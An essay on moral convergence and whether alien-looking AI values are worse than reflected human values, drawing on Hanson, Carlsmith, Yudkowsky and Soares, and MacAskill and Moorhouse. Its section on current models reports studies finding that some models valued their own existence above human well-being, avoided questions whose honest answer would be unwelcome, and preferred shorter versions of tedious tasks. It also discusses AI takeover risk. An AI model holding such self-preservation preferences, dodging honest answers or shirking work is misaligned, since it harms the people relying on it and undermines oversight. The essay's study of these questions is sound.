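If a person's view moves by 0.08 standard deviations each year, the effect of the full conversations about immigrants, and none of that movement fades, it moves four standard deviations in fifty years. That is further than nearly anyone in their society now stands from the average. If half the movement fades each year, the total never exceeds 0.16. The person will also hear arguments for the other side, which may cancel what remains. Over centuries, then, how long an effect lasts and whether arguments tend to favour one side matter more than the size of the effect in one experiment. Few experiments last long enough to measure well how quickly effects fade.

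The experiments also took place in societies that already valued equality and kindness, and in most of them researchers asked people to apply those values to animals, immigrants or transgender people. They show that argument can produce the kind of change step 2 describes, but they cannot show how much of the historical change it produced, or how it would affect someone who, like Cassius, gave little weight to the lives of slaves.

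Disagreement among philosophers is no better a guide to the distant future. Bourget and Chalmers asked about questions that philosophers still dispute, which did not include whether slavery is permissible. A survey of open disputes will always make a field look divided, however much the field has settled. Philosophers also have only one career each in which to reflect, mostly in similar universities, and none of them has been able to learn everything relevant or exchange views with people from very different societies.

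The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of Kantian ethics, consequentialism and contractualism (which asks what principles everyone could accept) coincide, and that their defenders have been working toward the same theory from different directions. Many other philosophers were not convinced. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit had pointed out that few people had ever worked on ethics full time without religious assumptions, so nobody could yet predict whether everyone would come to agree.

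## From human moral history to the goals of AI

According to step 4 of the argument, people alive today would, after much more reflection, hold values that now look alien to them. The conclusion, in step 5, is that an AI's values are not worse than those reflected human values merely because they look alien too. The evidence so far comes from people who reflected for a few decades at most and had little power to remake the world. Writers on AI disagree about how much they can infer from this evidence about their own descendants, let alone about machines.

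### Hanson's argument from cultural change

In 2023, when chatbots had just made many people afraid of AI, Hanson argued that future humans would not share our values even if nobody built advanced AI. He relied on three premises:

1. Human beings are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have found.
2. Over the last hundred thousand years, cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
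3. That pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If so, our descendants will soon have very different values. Hanson calls them "unaligned", the usual word for an AI whose goals conflict with what people want. At fifty times the present pace, one decade would bring as much change as five centuries do now, so people alive today might have to live alongside more powerful descendants whose values they abhor. Hanson admits some differences between these descendants and the AI people fear. In the most dramatic stories, a single AI changes very fast and takes over, which would leave older humans less hope of keeping their property. But he doubts it matters much whether the descendants are machines.

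The premise about pace has some support, since countries with similar incomes tend to hold similar values. But fast change need not take values far. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases several debates in which Hanson, defending his view, suggests that wealth has moved people partway back from the values of farmers, such as obedience, to those of foragers, such as democracy and sexual freedom. If economic growth can reverse an earlier change, much faster growth might change values a lot and still leave them close to where they started.

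How far values have moved also depends on how one describes them. In Hanson's example, a person may want a particular song to survive, or hip hop, or music in general, or only some difficult activity that lets people show skill. Hanson knows of no principle for choosing among these. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggested to him that core values such as happiness had changed little while others came and went, which is close to hypothesis C. Hanson replied that people do not know which of their goals are basic. For example, they can't tell whether they want profits to be liked or want to be liked to make profits. This makes hypothesis C hard to establish, but it is equally a problem for Hanson's claim that human values could change to any degree.

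Hanson also thinks that argument has little influence on moral change and that people mostly go along with the world as it changes. He is in effect denying step 2, so his conclusion is about the values people will come to hold, whereas step 4 is about the values they would hold after reflection. In another of the debates that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz said that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock of the modern world and, on reflection, endorse most of its values. Hanson listed what such a person would miss, including worship of the gods, respect for elders and devotion to family above romance. Mowshowitz answered that much ancient worship was a transaction, which people would give up once they learned that it brought them nothing. That may be true of many worshippers of Apollo, but not of Aquinas, who loved God for God's own sake.

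### Carlsmith's replies to Hanson

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how much present values would horrify the Greeks after they had time to reflect. But he is willing to suppose that ordinary drift would eventually produce humans whose world we would consider worthless, even on reflection. He argues that this would give people who care about the future a reason to influence human values too, but no reason to worry less about AI.

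People can exert such influence without fixing today's opinions in place, since they can leave room for changes they would endorse on reflection. They can also do so without brainwashing anyone. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If you divert the boulder toward a button that creates Bill, who follows moral rules, you have not tampered with Sally's mind, because she never existed.

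Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks did not make the future more Greek. Carlsmith replies that this is a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad to have been given their own values rather than others, and even beings who wanted to maximize suffering would be. He thinks the better question is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad on reflection. If a good argument would have convinced Aristotle that nobody is by nature a slave, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson cannot argue that reflection would have won the Greeks over, because he denies that reason had much to do with the change in values. He seems to hold both that our values would horrify the Greeks even on reflection and that we should follow their example, which could leave us with successors whose values would horrify us in the same way.

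Another of Hanson's reasons for restraint is that it would be unfair to deny our descendants the choices our ancestors left to us. Williams similarly said that the right legacy to future people was free inquiry, and Carlsmith also feels uneasy about controlling what future people value. But even if this argument is right about what we may do to our descendants, their values could still be bad.

Hanson does not think that AI values will be especially strange. He expects companies to design AIs to fit into human jobs, and he expects the laws and social pressure that restrain people to restrain AIs too. Carlsmith thinks Hanson infers too quickly that AIs doing human jobs will have human values. Laws that protect people may also stop working once AIs hold most of the power to enforce them.

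### The fragility of value

Much of the worry about AI values rests on the claim in Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that a future whose goals did not inherit human morality in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". He fears a dull future, but he has no objection to a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he could not share and whose life stories he could never understand. He thinks the future looks like that if things go well. So he accepts something like step 5 when "alien" means reaching different verdicts, or having reasons that people today cannot follow.

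Each of his examples leaves out one part of human value. A mind that lacked boredom might replay a single excellent experience forever. Another might want people to feel that they had made a discovery or helped a friend, without caring whether they had. A third might value discoveries but not consciousness, and keep making them when no conscious being was left to enjoy them.

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning behind such examples. Two sets of values can agree closely about the choices people ordinarily face. But a very powerful optimizer searches a far larger range of possibilities, most of them unlike the cases in which the two sets agreed. The future that scores highest on one set may score no better on the other than a future picked at random. Writers on AI call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide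 once people aim at it.

Whether omitting one value ruins a future depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose a future has ten ingredients, each scored from 0 to 1, and an AI maximizes nine of them but lets the tenth fall to 0. The future is worth 0.9 if its worth is the average of the scores, but 0 if it is their product. Consciousness may work like a factor in a product, since a joy that nobody feels seems worth nothing, but a future without a sense of humour would probably still be worth something. Yudkowsky claims only that more than one ingredient is essential in the way consciousness may be.

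Carlsmith quotes a different doubt from Grace. Human faces are fragile too, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet programs that learn to produce faces almost never leave out the nose. An AI that learned values from examples might likewise make many small errors but not the ones that would destroy everything.

### Humans as paperclip maximizers to one another

The fragility argument is that small differences in values lead to worthless futures under extreme optimization. If that is true, the differences between people's values should do so too. Carlsmith has friends who see nothing wrong with endless repetition or with perfect experiences that are not real. If they still thought so after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard, putting them in charge of the universe would be about as dangerous as putting a paperclip AI in charge.

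Classical and negative utilitarians think in similar ways and even read the same blogs, but they might use unlimited power very differently. A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian who wants only to prevent suffering might empty it of life, which Benatar would also prefer. Even people who agreed that only pleasure matters might settle on slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each might find the other's universe nearly worthless. Egoists disagree for a simpler reason, since Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

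If this reasoning is sound, people should trust only their own current values, because even a book or a love affair might slightly change the values they hold later. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and he thinks that a great many people's values would lead to something much better than paperclips. But anyone who rejects it has to argue either that value is less fragile than Yudkowsky thinks, which also makes AI less worrying, or that people's values would converge if they reflected, a psychological claim that Carlsmith thinks nobody has yet defended.

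### What humans share

The natural defence of that claim is that humans have a great deal in common. They have bodies that feel pain, they grow up in the care of other people, and they feel grief, shame and affection. Mowshowitz told Hanson that he would be mostly content with a galaxy that had the values of China in 2000 BC, because of how biological human beings work. Old texts partly support him. Augustine's writing on the Donatists and Seneca's on his slaves are easy to follow because both men began from concerns that modern readers still have.

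Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that an AI need not share any of this. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess that empathy arose from early humans' need to predict one another. Because their brains were very similar, they could predict how someone would react by imagining being that person. They couldn't fully separate imagining a feeling from having it, which is why people wince when somebody else drops a rock on a toe.

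An AI does not start with a human body or brain to use as a model of other people, so it has to learn how they work from the outside. It may learn to predict their pain very well without caring about it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a robot arm, which does the work of a human arm without blood. They would be sad, but not shocked, to find that only 1 percent of alien species cared about beings like us, and they think such care is even less likely to appear by itself in an AI.

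They add that human biology was not enough either. They think opposition to slavery depended on the Christian belief that God made everyone, and they doubt that humanity would have come to oppose it otherwise. This is plausible for Britain's antislavery movement, but the moral objection itself did not require Christianity, since Alcidamas and Wang Mang raised it without Christian belief. Religion may have mattered more for turning the objection into a movement.

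Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect all humans to agree perfectly, even with full knowledge of the facts, but they think a large majority would press a button to prevent the death of all life on Earth. This is a fair answer to the fear that humans are as alien to one another as an AI might be, because people who would disagree about the ideal universe can still agree that some outcomes are very bad.

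Carlsmith replied to them in November 2025, shortly before he took a job at the AI company Anthropic. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he points out that developers first train AI systems on a vast amount of human writing, so the systems learn concepts such as honesty and harm early. By contrast, evolution could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene. An AI may understand honesty without caring about it, but Carlsmith thinks a concept is more likely to become part of an AI's goals if the AI learns it early. He still finds it plausible that a full understanding of current systems would reveal quite strange motives.

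Developers could also try to give AIs something like the innate drives behind human kindness. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* explores whether future AIs with brain-like designs could have such drives, but nobody yet knows what code would produce them.

### The values that current models express

Language models are a partial test of Carlsmith's suggestion, since they learn from human text. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models from American and Chinese companies 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit. For each dilemma, the models chose between actions that expressed different values, such as security, tradition or kindness. The researchers counted how often each model favoured each of ten values. The models' average choices correlated at 0.99 with those of 47 American participants. Any two models correlated at 0.99 or more, while pairs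 of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

The models therefore resembled the average person more closely than individual people resembled one another. But language models also wrote the actions. If they tended to make kind actions sound sensible and power-seeking ones sound foolish, people and models would have made similar choices whatever their values.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found larger differences. He asked 21 models how wrong various acts were in 116 short scenes, and compared their answers with those of a representative sample of Americans. Most models judged cruelty, unfairness and interference with liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and were more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and acts that people find disgusting. More capable models from the same company generally differed more from the human average.

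The theory of argument advantage predicts that human opinion will move in this direction. The models may simply have moved further that way than we have, but they could equally reflect the preferences of the companies that trained them or the kind of text they learned from. Kirgis cannot tell where in training the differences arose. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that English-language training text can tilt models toward Western values, and that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

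Averages can also hide particular values that are much stranger. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two states of the world they preferred, drawing on 500 possibilities such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They assumed that a model's utility for an outcome x varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), so the probability that it prefers x to y is

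P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and the two variances add up to 1, the model prefers x about 84 percent of the time. Larger models fitted this description better. They also rarely preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, which happened in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples for the largest. Some models placed more value on their own existence than on human well-being.

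The models in that study only had to name a preference, but Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they picked. The models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and preferred scientific and technical work to real estate work. When they could write about anything, 84 percent of their 400 essays were contemplative, often about memory, attention or silence.

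Wang and colleagues argue that training does not obviously explain many of these preferences, since companies reward models for doing tedious work. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. If this trend continues, more powerful AIs may have more definite preferences that nobody intended. But humans can understand wanting to avoid tedium and think about silence. The researchers also had no human participants, so they could not measure how far the models' preferences differ from ours.

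A model's stated values are an uncertain guide to its behavior. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.3 between the values that models expressed in a questionnaire and those behind their choices. People showed a similar gap, with a correlation of about 0.4. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work in which the consistency of a model's values depended strongly on how researchers asked about them.

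It is also unclear what a model would value after reflection, which step 5 needs for its comparison. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated values with the advice they gave, and found that reasoning before answering did not close the gap between them. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), three models changed their main ethical theory in more than half of the transitions between consecutive reasoning steps, and kept to one theory throughout in fewer than a fifth of cases. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that reasoning shifted the values models expressed, in a direction that depended on whether they had gone through alignment training. A few paragraphs of reasoning are a poor substitute for long reflection, but even they can lead a model away from its first answer.

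### MacAskill and Moorhouse on moral convergence

If reflection would lead people in many directions, there is no single set of human reflected values to compare an AI's values with. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would converge on the right values and act on them. Their standard is a mostly-great future, which MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the collection that includes the essay, defines as one at least half as good as the best that humanity could achieve if things went exceptionally well. They think very few futures meet this standard.

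People today agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people who value pleasure and people who value getting what one wants will start to want different things. Some present agreement also results from pressure. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy after a long campaign by the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

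Past moral progress is also weak evidence, partly because people judge it by the standards it produced. Liberal values may also have spread because they suit economies that depend on educated workers. If so, they could lose that advantage once AI does most of the work. If China had industrialized first, the values now spreading around the world might be less individualistic.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think people overlook moral losses. On the view that more happy lives make the world better, small families have been a large loss. If American women had kept having at least four children each on average, the country would now have more than a billion people. Few would count the shift to smaller families as moral decline, but whether it was one depends on a question philosophers still dispute.

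A further reason is that progress often came from the people who were being wronged. They argued, protested and went on strike, as we would expect from Anderson's account of abolition, but chickens cannot do this. Engineers may also learn to design digital minds that never complain and enjoy their servitude. Such minds would in effect be the natural slaves that Aristotle wrongly thought he saw around him, and they would not rebel to correct the mistake.

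MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people with different starting points to ask AI advisers for different kinds of advice, and many to ignore advice they dislike, even though very capable advisers could correct many errors of fact and logic. They think many people would regard their more reflective selves as undesirably alien, which directly supports step 4. For example, you might still buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspect that, after countless years of reflection, you would see no reason to favour them over a stranger.

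MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in bargaining than in convergence. For example, people with ordinary tastes might keep the Milky Way while those who want to maximize happiness take the other galaxies. Partly for this reason, MacAskill now expects the future, if humanity survives, to achieve 5 to 10 percent of its potential value on average, up from less than 1 percent in his 2022 book.

### Reflection as a random walk

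MacAskill and Moorhouse picture reflection as a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but that is no reason to think they will be close after a hundred miles. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that humanity's reflection so far is equivalent to about the first ten metres.

A simple calculation shows why such a short walk reveals so little. Let x be the position of some value on a scale, and let it move at each step by a random amount of typical size s. In one version it moves freely. In the other, something also pulls it back toward its starting point, removing 1 percent of its distance from there at each step:

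free: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + sεₜ

with a pull: xₜ₊₁ = 0.99xₜ + sεₜ

Here ε is a random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After n steps, the typical distance from the start is s√n in the free version and s√[(1 − 0.99²ⁿ) / (1 − 0.99²)] in the other.

| Steps | Moving freely | With a 1 percent pull |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2s | 3.0s |
| 100 | 10s | 6.6s |
| 10,000 | 100s | 7.1s |

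After 10 steps the two versions are almost indistinguishable. A move of 3s would be about equally probable under both, so someone who began at even odds between them would stay about there. To reach odds of ten to one, they would typically need to follow more than a thousand independent values, and moral views in different societies are far from independent. After 10,000 steps the difference is enormous. A value that moves freely may be almost anywhere, while one with a weak pull has hardly gone further than it had after 100 steps.

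This illustration is not fitted to history. The pull might represent shared human nature, or a moral truth that people gradually learn to see. It might also draw different people toward different points, so that their values would settle without ever agreeing. Nobody knows how many steps human history amounts to. If it were thousands, the survival of friendship, parental love and pity since ancient times would be good evidence of a pull, but if it were about ten, we would expect them to have survived with or without one.

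### Conditions without a historical precedent

A longer historical record would still leave gaps, because every moral change that historians have studied happened in human brains. Romans, Quakers and Jains reasoned from very different beliefs but had the same basic emotions, so their histories cannot show what a mind without those emotions would come to value. Models trained on human text are somewhere between humans and such a mind, because they learn how people describe pity but do not necessarily learn to feel it.

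People have also never been able to redesign themselves. Drugs, education and religious discipline change what a person wants, but only within limits set by the body. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine some people staying as they are, others enhancing their biology, and others copying their minds onto computers and rewriting them in many different ways. If someone can remove their capacity for grief in an afternoon, grief no longer holds their values in place, so the pull in the second version of the walk could disappear.

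Nobody has had the power to optimize the world for their values, either. Emperors depended on soldiers and tax collectors, and rivals could overthrow them. Carlsmith points out that people live together without agreeing on an ideal universe, partly because no one is strong enough to impose their own. Most human values may therefore have been relatively harmless largely because of a balance of power that advanced AI could upset. Many AIs with different values might preserve some balance among themselves, but this would not help humans if the AIs did not need them.

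A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that if powerful newcomers with different values were always bad for us, population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, which it does not seem to be. This is a good objection to fearing newcomers only because their values differ. But human newcomers arrive as babies, grow up among people who already have values, and need other people for most of what they want. The reader accepted that AIs could be different if they had warlike tendencies or no place in human culture.

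### Strangeness as evidence about an AI's values

Strangeness may be some evidence that an AI's values are bad, even if step 5 is right that it proves nothing by itself. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 95 percent of AI value systems that would lead to a worthless future look alien to us, and that 60 percent of acceptable ones do too. Someone who started at even odds should then raise the probability of a worthless future to about 61 percent on learning that an AI's values look alien. The more often good values would look strange to us, the weaker this evidence becomes.

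Step 5 also gives no positive reason to approve of an AI. Showing that its values are acceptable would require knowing what it would do with great power and whether people would endorse the result once they understood it. The history of abolition cannot establish either of these things for a particular AI.

An AI could have strange values and still be safe to use. Carlsmith imagines one that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in every case its developers tested but differs in others. If such an AI were free to remake the universe, the difference could be disastrous. If it only had to refuse to lie its way into power, schmonesty might keep it useful and controllable even if its values weren't good, because the two concepts could agree in all the dangerous cases that actually arise.

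Familiar values can be dangerous too. Any reader of Aquinas could follow the reasons of an AI that burned heretics to save souls, but people would still be right to stop it.
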